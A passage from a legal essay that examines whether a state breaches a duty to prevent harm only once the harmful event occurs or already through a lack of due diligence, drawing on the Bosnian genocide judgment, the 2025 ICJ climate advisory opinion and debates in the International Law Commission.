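Serbia had also breached the Court's provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. On 8 April 1993, less than three weeks after Bosnia sued, the Court ordered Yugoslavia to take "all measures within its power" to prevent genocide, and in particular to ensure that armed units it supported, and any organisations or persons under its "control, direction or influence", did not commit it. The Court reaffirmed these measures in September 1993.

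In 2007 the Court held that the orders had been binding from the outset, even though it had not said until 2001 that such orders bind the parties. It then found that Serbia had violated both instructions in respect of the Srebrenica massacres.

The Court drew its conclusion about the order directly from its earlier findings about July 1995. It did not consider whether inaction alone would have breached the order. This part of the judgment therefore supports the conduct view less than the order's wording suggests. The order required Belgrade to take all measures within its power, which reads like a duty of effort that Belgrade could have violated in 1993 or 1994 by doing nothing about a known risk.

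The orders did matter to the main finding, however. Gattini points out that the Court relied on them in assessing Serbia's efforts, because they had placed Serbia under a stricter and more specific duty than other parties to the Convention. They also make it hard to believe that Belgrade was unaware of the danger, since the Court had warned it of a grave risk of genocide more than two years earlier.

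### Responsible, but not liable to pay

Although Serbia was responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, the Court refused to order it to pay compensation. In paragraph 462 the Court said it could award compensation only if it could conclude, "with a sufficient degree of certainty", that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had complied with the Convention. Serbia had significant means of influence over the Bosnian Serbs, but nobody had shown that these would have been enough. The Court therefore gave Bosnia only a formal declaration of the breach, which in law is a form of satisfaction.

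The Court thus required causation for compensation but not for breach. Gattini considers this self-defeating, citing the causal requirement in the Commission's 1978 commentary. If Serbia's inaction did not cause the genocide, he argues, Serbia did not breach the duty, unless a state can breach it even when no genocide occurs. The Court had expressly rejected that possibility.

The Court has a reasonable answer to the charge of contradiction. Breach and reparation are separate questions under the ILC Articles, so a state can be responsible for a failure whose effects nobody can establish. Similarly, a hospital that neglects a patient who would probably have died anyway has still done wrong, even if it owes nothing for the death. But this answer makes the event requirement harder to justify. If the wrong is the neglect, and the neglect need not have caused anything, it is not obvious why there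 should be no wrong until somebody else commits genocide.

Gattini's other objection to the ruling on compensation seems stronger. The Court asked whether Serbia had caused *all* the damage from the genocide, and the answer was almost bound to be no. Pressure from Belgrade might have saved some of the victims, even if not all. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for the damage to British ships and the deaths of sailors, although somebody else had laid the mines. In the genocide case, it hardly considered whether Serbia's inaction had been one cause among several. Gattini would have liked the Court to order something for the survivors, such as psychological treatment or a documentation centre.

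The best defence of the Court here is that Bosnia sought compensation mainly for the commission of genocide, and its own counsel had suggested a declaration as the natural remedy for a failure to prevent it. There was also no obvious way to work out how many people Serbia could have saved.

### Should a flagrant failure escape if nothing happens?

Several scholars object to the event requirement. Gattini asks why a state that manifestly failed in its duty should escape responsibility because third parties stopped the genocide at the last moment. He cites the French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy, who argues that a breach of a duty of effort should depend only on what the state did, not on whether it achieved the result. Forlati agrees that it "seems unreasonable" to exclude responsibility in such cases, at least when the omission is flagrant.

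Gattini himself replies that if others stop a genocide at the last moment, the people planning it will usually have already committed conspiracy or attempt, both of which the Convention covers. The gap in the law is therefore narrower than it first appears, but it remains where a state ignores a serious risk of genocide for years and the danger recedes before anyone has formed a plan.

Forlati accepts that it may be hard to foresee when and where genocide will happen, and that events sometimes turn out well even if nobody intervenes. If underestimating a danger were always a breach, many governments could be found in breach on the basis of forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Still, this seems to be a reason to require clear evidence of a serious risk, which the Court already required for the duty to arise.

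Forlati also criticises the Court for saying that a state is responsible if it "manifestly" failed to take measures within its power. She asks why a failure has to be manifest, since the Court had not required this two years earlier, when it held Uganda responsible for failing to prevent abuses in the part of the Congo it occupied. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights had explicitly rejected the British government's proposal of a similar threshold for the duty to protect life.

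She also offers a reason for the high threshold. The duty to prevent genocide extends to events far outside a state's own territory, and governments have a lot of discretion in how they respond to a complicated crisis abroad. A high threshold gives a finding of breach a firm legal basis and protects it from accusations of political bias.

Much the same worry led Calle y Calle to want the 1978 article to cover only manifest failures. That limit weakens the case for the event requirement, because it already gives governments considerable protection against opportunistic claims about minor shortcomings, and a failure can be manifest before anyone has died. The Court imposed both limits without explaining why it also needed the event requirement.

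Forlati's proposal would not change Article 14(3). States could agree on binding rules that specify what they must do when there is a risk of genocide, and a state that ignored such a rule would be in breach even if others averted the genocide. Ago made the same exception for duties to take specified measures.

### Genocide cases since 2007

The Court applied the event requirement again in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015). It held that neither side had proved genocide during the war in Croatia, and that no question of responsibility for failing to prevent it could therefore arise. It did not consider whether there had been a serious risk.

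The International Court of Justice next ruled on the merits of a genocide claim in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on 19 November 2026. The case concerned the military's 2017 "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for genocide. The judgment is final, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes, so Myanmar cannot appeal.

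The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes there, reports in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that this finding concerned individuals who committed genocide alongside the security forces. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, adds that Myanmar had done nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. Unlike Serbia, Myanmar was therefore responsible both for genocide by its own forces and for failing to restrain others who took part.

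According to the guide, the judges divided nine to six on whether Myanmar had committed genocide, nine to six on whether it had failed to prevent it, and eleven to four on whether it had failed to punish it. These votes are roughly what one would expect if the event requirement still applied, since a judge who was not convinced that genocide had occurred could not find a failure to prevent it. But the judges may have had other reasons for voting as they did.

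Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, takes a different view of the Court's current position. Writing two weeks after the judgment, he reports that the Court now recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. In 2007, the Court treated a serious risk as enough to trigger the duty but not to establish a breach.

Such a change could mean that a state can now breach the duty even if no genocide ever follows, which is the conduct view. A smaller change would still require genocide to occur, but would date the breach back to when the state first ignored the risk. The Commission rejected such backdating in 1978, so even the smaller change would depart from Article 14(3) as the Court applied it in 2007. On either reading, paragraph 431 would no longer be a reliable statement of the law on genocide. But Myanmar's case did not test the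 conduct view, because the genocide had already taken place.

In *South Africa v. Israel*, the Court ordered Israel in January 2024 to take all measures within its power to prevent acts of genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. The order was interim and did not decide whether Israel had breached the Genocide Convention. When the Court later made a finding of genocide against Myanmar, AFP described it as the Court's first against any state, which means the Court had not yet made one against Israel.

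In *Nicaragua v. Germany*, Nicaragua accuses Germany of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza, partly by supplying Israel with arms. In April 2024 the Court declined to order interim measures against Germany but refused to dismiss the case. It reminded states that they must use all reasonably available means to prevent genocide once they are, or should be, aware of a serious danger of it. It did not decide whether a state can breach that duty if no genocide occurs.

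The event requirement matters more in this case than in Myanmar's because Israel is not a party to it. The Court will not normally decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of an absent state. The Court could hold Germany responsible for failing to prevent genocide on the event view only after finding that genocide had taken place, which would be very hard to separate from a ruling against Israel. On the conduct view, it would only need to find that Germany knew, or should have known, of a serious risk and did too little about it.

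## The view that failing to take care is itself the breach

On the conduct view, a state that knows a plant is unsafe breaks the law when it stops inspecting it, whether or not harm follows. A member of the International Law Commission supported this view from the day the Commission first debated Ago's draft.

### Two objections from 1978

Paul Reuter asked whether a state could be held responsible for neglecting precautions only after a pollution disaster had happened. According to the International Law Commission's record of the meeting, he thought the answer depended on whether anyone could have assessed the risk beforehand. If nobody could, the risk became known only through the damage, and the state apparently had no duty to guard against it. But if the state could define the risk precisely in advance, it had to take proportionate measures, and failing to take them was itself a breach.

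This claim is narrower than it may seem. Suppose a government's engineers calculate that a dam above a foreign town has a one in fifty chance of failing each year. On Reuter's test, the government is in breach if it leaves the dam alone. It probably would not be in breach if it had only heard general worries about old dams.

Reuter's other example is weaker. He imagined an ambassador who escapes an attempt on his life by his own efforts, and asked whether the host state avoids responsibility because there was no damage. Ago could answer that the attempt was itself the event the state had to prevent. He could not answer the pollution example this way, because if an unsafe plant has never leaked, nothing has happened that could be called the event.

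Frank Njenga questioned Ago's description of the duty. He found it unclear whether the article concerned an obligation to provide protection or an obligation to prevent an event, and thought it was the former. If a host state owes an embassy protection, it breaches that duty on any day it provides none, much as a security firm breaks its contract by sending no guards to a warehouse, even if no thief comes. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which Nikolai Ushakov quoted at the same meeting, fits this reading because it requires the host to take "all appropriate steps" to protect a mission's premises.

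But Njenga did not follow his argument to its conclusion. He proposed that a breach should exist if there is a lack of prevention "and if the event in question occurs", which is Ago's rule stated positively. He therefore supports the conduct view's description of the duty but not its account of the breach.

Ago made a concession that helps the conduct view more. He said that a state breaches a duty by tolerating terrorist organisations on its territory whose activities are aimed at another state, even if they have not yet committed any violence there. He put this duty outside his article because it requires specific conduct. Still, a government that knows about a training camp and does nothing has both tolerated the group and failed to take precautions against its attacks. If a tribunal can judge the toleration before anyone is hurt, it is hard to see why it could not also judge the failure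 to take precautions.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

The most important judicial support for Reuter's position came 47 years later, in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and does not decide a dispute between states. In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly had asked the Court what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow for states whose acts and omissions have caused significant harm to the climate. Harrison reports in *The International Court of Justice’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that more than ninety states and international organisations sent written submissions.

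The central duty in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties. Under paragraph 274, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even where "no harm has yet been caused".

The care a state owes depends on the probability and gravity of the harm taken together (paragraph 275). A depot that will probably kill some fish in a border stream may therefore call for less care than a dam that is unlikely to fail but would drown a town across the border if it did.

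The Court also said that due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. The state must look for the scientific information it needs to assess a risk, so it cannot easily use ignorance as an excuse, although the Court made some allowance for states that lack the resources. It must also assess the effects of significant projects in advance and sometimes notify and consult other states.

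A state is also not allowed to wait for scientific certainty. In paragraph 294 the Court agreed with an earlier law of the sea opinion that a state fails to meet its due diligence obligation if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a considerably lower threshold than Reuter's precisely defined risk.

A supporter of the event view can accept almost all of this. In the 2007 genocide case, the Court also held that the duty to prevent arises before anyone has died and requires due diligence, yet it dated the breach from the start of the genocide. The 2025 opinion differs mainly in what the Court said about responsibility.

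### A wrongful act without harm

In paragraph 409 the Court wrote that a state "commits an internationally wrongful act entailing its responsibility" if it does not exercise due diligence in its duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and added no further condition.

The preceding sentences closely follow the 2007 genocide judgment. There the Court said that a state is not responsible just because it did not achieve the desired result, but is responsible if it "manifestly" failed to take the measures within its power. In 2025 the Court repeated this without the word "manifestly". It also left out the requirement that the event occur, which it had added in the next paragraph of the 2007 judgment.

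Other parts of the opinion also suggest that a breach does not require the event to occur, though the Court might have left out the event requirement without meaning to change the law. In paragraph 433 it said that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation matters when the injured state wants reparation. The Court's examples of possible wrongful acts in paragraph 444 include failing to regulate emissions and failing to conduct environmental impact assessments, both of which can happen long before anyone suffers harm.

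Paragraph 445 may matter most in practice. There the Court said that a state's obligations to stop a wrongful act and not to repeat it apply "irrespective of the existence of harm". A state can only have a duty to stop a wrong it is already committing. In the earlier hypothetical of the uninspected plant, the conduct view lets the neighbour allege a breach in the spring of 2028 and demand that inspections resume as a remedy. On the event view, the neighbour can only remind the host of its duty until the toxic cloud arrives.

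The Court applied the same reasoning to private companies. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for these companies' emissions. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate the companies with due diligence, so their conduct does not need to be attributed to the state.

Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, thinks this settles the matter. She argues that causing harm is not an element of a duty whose purpose is to prevent harm. Some of the Court's earlier environmental judgments, such as *Pulp Mills* (2010), had seemed to suggest otherwise. If a state's measures are not commensurate with the risk, it may face the legal consequences of a wrongful act. Other states need to prove that it caused harm only if they want compensation.

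Brunnée overstates the point when she writes that the Court "could not have been more explicit". The statement she quotes in support combines words from two separate paragraphs. In paragraph 427 the Court said that failing to protect the climate system may be a wrongful act, and in paragraph 433 it said that responsibility in general does not depend on causing harm. Her conclusion is a reasonable inference from the two, and paragraph 409 supports it, but the Court could have said explicitly that a state breaches the duty even if the harm never happens.

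### Whether the event had already happened

A supporter of the event view can reply that the danger before the Court had already materialised, since the Court found in paragraph 278 that greenhouse gases are already causing significant harm to the climate system. If that harm is the event, the event has occurred and is continuing, so a careless state is in breach on either view.

On this reading, paragraph 433 means roughly what the Court held in 2007. A state is responsible for failing to prevent an event only if the event occurs, but the state's failure need not have caused it. Serbia was responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica even though nobody had shown that its efforts would have stopped it. Similarly, a state could be responsible for failing to prevent climate change even if its own failure made no measurable difference.

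The wording of paragraph 429 supports this reading, since it describes the wrongful act as unlawful conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system". The General Assembly's second question was also limited to states that had caused significant harm, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when a state's neglect has harmed nobody.

However, the wording of paragraph 429 probably comes from the General Assembly's question. The Court was discussing whether scientists can work out each state's contribution to climate change. Four paragraphs later, it directly considered whether responsibility requires proof of harm and said that it does not. A court's direct rejection of a condition normally deserves more weight than its earlier mention of that condition in passing.

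Paragraphs 274 and 409, read together, are also hard to reconcile with the event view. In them, the Court said that the duty covers situations in which no harm has occurred, and that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not perform the duty with due diligence. If the Court thought that the wrong depended on later harm, this was the obvious place to say so, as it had in 2007.

Ago's distinction between an event and damage helps less here than it did with the ambassador. This duty requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, so the harm is itself the event. If responsibility can exist without harm, it can therefore exist without the event.

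A defender of the event view could still argue that a breach requires harm to the climate system, but not injury to a particular state. This reading is possible, because paragraph 433 goes on to discuss the damage that an injured state must prove to obtain reparation. But the Court did not make that distinction, and "irrespective of the existence of harm" is an odd way to say that some harm must exist but need not have reached the claimant.

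### What the Court left open

The Court declined to say when a breach of the climate obligations begins. Some participants had relied on the ILC's rules about continuing acts in Article 14 and about acts that become wrongful through accumulation in Article 15. The Court replied in paragraph 423 that dating a breach requires assessing a particular state's conduct, which was outside the scope of the opinion. It did not consider how Article 14(3) applies to a duty of due diligence.

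The authority for the conduct view has a gap because the Court did not explain how paragraph 409 of the climate opinion fits with paragraph 431 of the genocide judgment, where it held that the event must occur for a State to breach the duty to prevent it.

The idea that environmental law has its own rules on responsibility does not reconcile them either, because the Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties had replaced the general rules. It quoted the genocide judgment for the principle that those rules do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed otherwise. If Article 14(3) is a general rule, as the Court said in 2007, it also covers any environmental duty that fits its terms.

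The judges do not seem to have disagreed about this. In the operative part of the International Court of Justice (2025) opinion, they agreed unanimously that breaching any of the obligations they had identified is an internationally wrongful act. Peter Tomka, who had also sat in the genocide case, was among them. Eleven of the fourteen judges added opinions or declarations, but the disagreements that legal scholars have discussed concern other matters. Harrison reports that Judge Yusuf thought the Court's approach "excessively formalistic" because it did not address the large differences in how much states had contributed to climate change. Judge Nolte doubted that courts could derive fixed emission targets from customary law alone.

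### The law of the sea opinions

The passage about plausible risks in paragraph 294 comes from a 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on states that sponsor companies to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. As the International Court of Justice quotes it, the tribunal advised that a state "would not meet its obligation of due diligence" if it disregarded plausible indications of risk. By this standard, a sponsoring government that disregards test results suggesting a mining machine may leak oil has failed to meet its obligation before the machine enters the water.

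The tribunal returned to the subject in May 2024, in an opinion on climate change and the oceans that a group of small island states had requested. It assessed risk by combining probability and severity, an approach the International Court of Justice adopted a year later. It also advised that states must have a national system to regulate the dangerous activity and be vigilant enough to make it work. A government without such a system has already failed in its duty, whether or not the sea has been harmed.

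In the passages that the Court relied on, the tribunal judged states by what they did about a risk, not by what followed. This fits the conduct view but does not exclude the event view, because a state can fall short of the required standard for some time before a court would call the failure a breach. That was the Court's position in 2007. In paragraph 409, the Court went further than these passages and wrote that failing to exercise due diligence is a wrongful act.

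### Human rights cases about exposure to risk

Human rights courts have more often had to consider dangers that might never materialise, because a ruling after a person's death is of little use to that person.

In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Britain could extradite a German man to Virginia, where he faced a murder charge and possibly years on death row. It held that extradition would violate the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment because he would face a real risk of such treatment. The Court said it did not normally rule on potential violations, but made an exception because the suffering he risked was serious and irreparable.

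*Soering* shows that exposing someone to a risk of ill-treatment can be a wrong in itself, even if the ill-treatment never happens. But the wrong would have been Britain's own act of handing him over, not a failure to restrain somebody else, and it would have occurred only on extradition. The case is therefore better authority for a duty not to create a danger than for a duty to prevent one.

*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is closer. It concerned a large area of Campania, around Naples and Caserta, where people had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The Court held that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to respond with the necessary diligence to a serious, known risk. The residents who complained did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness.

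How far the case supports the conduct view depends on which event Italy had to prevent. If it was a death, the case supports that view, because the Court found a breach without needing to establish that a death had occurred. If it was the exposure of residents to toxic waste, the event view would give the same result, because the exposure had been going on for years. The right to life suggests that the event was a death, but the case did not involve a dangerous landfill that had never polluted anything.

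The European Court also found a breach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), which an association of older Swiss women had brought over their government's climate policy. According to Harrison, the shortcomings were largely gaps in regulation. Switzerland lacked an adequate binding framework or intermediate targets for reducing emissions until net neutrality. The Court was therefore mainly examining the quality of the government's precautions, although climate change was already under way.

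These cases are useful comparisons, but they do not establish a rule for all duties of prevention. The European Court was interpreting a treaty that protects the rights of individuals, and it tries to make those rights effective in practice. A state that complains about its neighbour's chemical plant relies on a different duty, which is owed to a state rather than to an individual.

### Judging care before anything goes wrong

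The conduct view requires a court to decide that a state was careless when nothing has yet gone wrong. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, agrees with the Court that the duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct and that this makes it no less binding. But he finds that the Court gave little guidance on how to assess compliance. The Court said the standard is stringent, courts should determine it objectively, and it depends on each state's capabilities and circumstances. Two governments could cite these statements to support opposite conclusions about the same policy.

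One approach would be to calculate each state's fair share of the global effort. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. Mayer notes that few courts have followed it, mostly because judges think such choices belong to governments.

Mayer instead proposes that courts look for signs that a state is, on the whole, making a proper effort. Courts might expect a diligent state to have a long-term strategy, medium-term targets, policies that could achieve them, and assessments of major projects. Repeated failure to take such steps would create a presumption of carelessness, which the state could rebut. Mayer reads this method as implicit in the opinion, so it is more his proposal than the Court's holding.

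This view works quite well for the chemical plant. A court could ask whether the host state has a licensing law, when officials last inspected the plant, whether they acted on what they found, and whether they told the neighbouring state. It could answer these questions without knowing whether the plant will ever leak. The Court also accepted that non-binding standards can help determine what due diligence requires, which may matter in fields with few binding rules, such as AI.

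A government's own documents may be the best evidence that it failed to take care. In the Swiss case, the emissions target did not follow the government's internal assessments, which showed that industrialised countries should cut their emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020. A court can see without hindsight that a government has ignored its own experts. Reuter's argument is also most persuasive in this situation, because the state itself has defined the risk.

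A court must also judge the state's care under the event view, because a breach requires carelessness as well as an event. After a disaster, the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable beforehand, and by then every missed warning will look obvious. A court that rules before any disaster avoids this hindsight bias, but it knows less about the danger and may take an unlikely one too seriously.

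In 1978 the Commission objected that it is often very hard to say when a state first became careless. This is true, but the difficulty matters less if the claimant mainly wants the state to start taking care, because the claimant then only needs to show that the state is careless now. The starting date would matter more for compensation, which in any case requires damage and proof of causation.

### The danger of opportunistic claims

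Another objection to the conduct view is Juan José Calle y Calle's concern that powerful states would exploit a broad duty of prevention. The climate opinion makes this concern more serious in one respect, because the International Court of Justice held in paragraph 440 that states owe all other states the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. Any state may therefore complain of a breach, even if the breach puts it in no particular danger.

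A state that has not suffered an injury cannot claim reparation for itself. It can demand that the careless state stop, give assurances for the future, and make reparation to any victims. But a government trying to restrain a rival's industry would hardly care about compensation, and would find a plausible allegation of breach useful enough.

The standard of care is the main protection against such claims. The risk must be of *significant* harm, a poor state need not do as much as a rich one, and governments keep some choice of means. Harrison expects courts to remain deferential and examine a state's reasoning rather than dictate its policies. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court let Switzerland decide how to correct its failings.

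This seems a good answer for disputes that reach a court. It is weaker when no court has jurisdiction, because the accuser then judges both how serious the risk is and whether the precautions are adequate. Specific procedural duties help somewhat, since outsiders can check fairly easily whether a government carried out an impact assessment or notified its neighbours, but less easily whether it did everything within its power.

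### How the climate opinion compares with the genocide judgment

An advisory opinion does not bind states the way a judgment does, but even a judgment binds only the parties to the case, so the 2007 judgment formally bound only Bosnia and Serbia. Other states and courts follow advisory opinions and judgments because of the Court's authority and the quality of its reasoning.

The Court did not give very full reasoning on the disputed point in either the 2007 genocide judgment or the 2025 climate opinion. A genocide had occurred when it said in 2007 that a State breaches the duty to prevent only if the event occurs. In 2025 it said that a lack of due diligence is wrongful, but climate change was causing harm at the time. It did not examine a case of carelessness without an event on either occasion. The genocide judgment has the advantage of addressing that situation expressly, while the climate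 opinion is later, unanimous and better suited to a duty of effort.

Harrison also criticises the Court for applying the customary duty to the climate without looking for supporting state practice. The International Law Commission had been more cautious a few years earlier, when it described the existence of such a duty as "still somewhat unsettled" for global damage to the atmosphere. Harrison thinks evidence of state practice might have supported the Court, since almost every state has joined the main climate treaty.

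However, that evidence would show only that the duty exists, not when a state breaches it. Ago claimed in 1978 that no state had ever alleged a breach for negligence alone, and the Court gave no examples of states that had. His survey had weaknesses, but the conduct view still lacks a comparable body of practice.

The opinion is also limited in scope. Paragraph 409 covers the duty to prevent environmental harm and the other obligations of conduct that the Court identified in answering the General Assembly's first question. It does not mention embassies, genocide or dangerous technologies. A claimant who wanted to extend it to another duty would need to show that this is also a duty to take care. The Commission's 2001 commentary offers some support, since it describes duties of prevention as usually best-efforts obligations.

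### The ruling that would settle the conflict

More advisory opinions on climate change are unlikely to resolve this dispute. The law of the sea tribunal, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice have already answered requests for such opinions, and IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) records that a fourth request was pending before the African Court in August 2026. Another court could not overrule the genocide judgment, and its judges could easily avoid the disputed question because climate change is already causing harm.

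A better test would be a case in which a serious danger had not yet caused harm. Suppose the neighbour in the earlier hypothetical sued in late 2028, while the plant was still uninspected and had never leaked, and asked only for a declaration of breach and an order to resume inspections. The Court would have to decide whether the host state had already breached its duty.

If the Court ruled for the neighbour, it would have to explain why Article 14(3) did not prevent that result. It could hold that Article 14(3) misstates customary law, or that the duty was not one to prevent a given event. Ruling for the host state because nothing had leaked would add a condition to paragraph 409 that the Court did not mention in 2025.

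Even if the neighbour clearly won, the event requirement might still apply to genocide. To remove it, the Court would have to hold that a state had violated the Genocide Convention by ignoring a serious risk of a genocide that never took place. The pending case *Nicaragua v. Germany* might raise the question. Until the Court rules that way, its 2007 and 2025 statements can both be right only if the duty to prevent genocide and the duty to prevent environmental harm are different kinds of duty.

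## The view that the wording of each duty decides

On the wording view, what a particular duty to prevent requires determines when a state breaches it. The duty to prevent genocide and the duty to prevent environmental harm can therefore be different kinds of duty. If a duty requires that something not happen, the state breaches it when that thing happens. If it requires the state to inspect, warn or make a proper effort, the state breaches it when it fails to do so. Article 14(3) then applies only to duties of the first kind.

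Ago accepted part of this, although he wrote the strictest version of the event view.

### The duties Ago left out of his rule

In his seventh report, published in a yearbook of the International Law Commission (1978), Ago explained why his article did not cover the duty not to tolerate groups hostile to a neighbouring government. He distinguished a duty's direct object from its indirect object. Breaking up such a group may well prevent an attack, but Ago called this an indirect effect. The duty directly requires the host state to dissolve the group as soon as it knows of the group's existence and aims.

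Ago treated pollution in the same way. According to the International Law Commission's record of 11 May 1978, he said that states may have a duty to take certain measures, such as passing laws, and may also have a duty to prevent particular discharges. Only the duty to prevent discharges came under his article. A treaty imposing a duty to take measures might, for example, give each party until the end of 2028 to ban ships from washing out their oil tanks near the coast. A party without such a ban on 1 January 2029 would be in breach even if no ship had washed out its tanks there.

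*Corfu Channel* shows that much can depend on how a court describes the duty. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching warships. Even if the mines had been there only since the night before, Albania had enough time to warn the ships, because its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion.

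R. Q. Quentin-Baxter, a New Zealand member of the International Law Commission, raised the Corfu Channel case in 1978 because he found it hard to classify. According to the Commission's record, he thought Albania's breach lay less in failing to prevent the deaths than in failing to give notice of the danger, though the harm also had to occur. Ago replied that this depended on the content of the duty. Albania's silence was itself a breach if it had a duty to warn the ships, but if its duty was to prevent the accident, it was in breach only once the accident happened.

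On Ago's account, Albania would have broken a duty to warn even if both destroyers had passed through the minefield untouched. The judgment does not confirm this, because the mines did explode and the Court had no reason to consider the alternative.

Ago's main example of a duty to prevent an event, the protection of embassies, does not fit his distinction well. The phrase "all appropriate steps" in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations reads like a duty to act. Nikolai Ushakov objected that nobody could list all the events a host state has to prevent, so this was not a duty to prevent a particular event. Ago still kept it within his article, presumably because the Convention lets the host state choose the steps.

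The wording view therefore has two versions. On the narrow version, which is Ago's, a duty is exempt from the event requirement only if it names a specific measure. On the broad version, a duty to take appropriate steps is exempt too. The narrow version barely differs from the event view, and the broad version comes close to the conduct view, since many treaties require appropriate steps. The Court's 1980 judgment on the United States embassy in Tehran does not help to choose between them, because Iran had failed to take appropriate steps and the event, the seizure of the embassy by militants, had already occurred.

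### What the Commission changed in 1999

Ago's articles stayed in the draft until the Commission revised the whole text under James Crawford. By then it was clear that Ago had reversed the usual French meanings of "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result". In French law, an obligation of conduct is a duty to make an effort. Ago used the term for a duty to perform a specific act, which made it stricter than an obligation of result.

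In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2573rd meeting* (1999), Crawford explained that a duty of prevention was an obligation of conduct in the French sense but an obligation of result under the draft. Bruno Simma, the German member, had already suggested that the Commission take comparative law more seriously, because this reversal had gone unnoticed for many years.

Several members took positions close to the wording view. Constantin Economides, a Greek member, agreed with Crawford that the content of a duty depends on the primary rule that creates it, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999). He thought some duties of prevention were obligations of conduct. He also complained that many states wrongly believed they could never be responsible for breaching such obligations, when a lack of due diligence could be enough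 to make them responsible.

Mauricio Herdocia Sacasa, a Nicaraguan member, argued that the moment of breach varies from one rule to another. He cited an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a law that applies immediately can violate human rights as soon as the state adopts it. On that reasoning, a state that adopted a law immediately taking away a minority's right to vote would be in breach before the next election.

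The event requirement was still part of the discussion, however. He Qizhi, the Chinese member, understood Crawford's written report to mean that damage, rather than the failure to take steps against it, triggers responsibility, and objected that lawyers did not usually understand duties of prevention this way.

According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999), Crawford summed up the debate on 19 May by saying the general view was that most duties of prevention, but not all, were obligations of means, also called obligations of conduct in the French sense. Forcing them all into one category would ignore the distinction between primary and secondary rules. Crawford also said the Commission could not turn duties of prevention into obligations of result, given the separate text it was drafting on transboundary harm.

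Two months later the Drafting Committee deleted Article 23, which made the event a condition of breach. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), the committee's chairman, Enrique Candioti, explained that members agreed with Crawford that Article 23 was confusing and that the obligation of prevention was "a form of obligation of result". That explanation seems to contradict Crawford's summary.

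Candioti may have been using Ago's vocabulary, in which this was correct. But he had just reported that the Committee preferred "means" to "conduct" because "conduct" was misleading, so one would expect him to use the French sense. He may also have misspoken, or the condensed record of his speech may contain an error. The Commission's final commentary of 2001 follows Crawford's summary in describing duties of prevention as usually best-efforts duties.

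### Why the timing rule survived

The Committee kept Ago's rule on timing as draft Article 24(3), which later became Article 14(3). Economides had suggested that the Commission might delete this paragraph on prevention, because he thought the paragraph on continuing acts already covered the situation.

Crawford disagreed, saying that a state might breach a duty of prevention by a single act, after which only the result continued. For example, an official might wrongly open the gates of a dam for ten minutes and flood a valley abroad for a week. The state's act would be over, but the breach could last as long as the flood. Crawford did not insist on a separate paragraph, though, and would have accepted a mention in the commentary.

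Robert Rosenstock, the American member, would have gone further than Economides. He thought the Commission could delete every rule on when a wrongful act begins and how long it lasts without losing anything, because lawyers could work this out from the primary rules with some logic and common sense.

Crawford was therefore defending a rule about how long a breach lasts, not the claim that no breach can exist before the event. Candioti's explanation in July partly supports this reading. He said the new paragraph "addressed only the question of continuing breaches", because the 1978 version had wrongly presumed that every breach of a duty to prevent continues. If so, Article 14(3) does not show that a careless state is not in breach until the event happens.

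The text of Article 14(3) fits this view less well, because it says that the breach "occurs when the event occurs". In the same speech, Candioti also described the paragraph as covering both the beginning and the duration of a breach. The Committee had removed any mention of the beginning from the paragraph on continuing acts because it was hard to say in the abstract when a wrongful act began, but it kept the starting point in the paragraph on prevention. Ushakov had questioned this starting point in 1978, as the International Law Commission records, but only because he thought the breach might arise during or after the event. He did not suggest that it might arise earlier.

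The record shows that the Commission dropped Article 23, under which there was a breach "only if" the state failed to prevent the event, and that many members thought the primary rule mattered more than any general classification. It does not prove that they rejected the event requirement. The Committee deleted the article together with two others that classified duties, in a chapter that members and governments found too detailed. According to the United Nations, Germany later welcomed the chapter's reduction from eleven articles to five because the old version had seemed somewhat overregulated, a reason unrelated to any theory of prevention.

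Even a clear statement in the record would have limited weight, because the Commission's members serve in a personal capacity. It would show how specialists understood the law in 1999, not what states had accepted.

### A duty to reduce a risk

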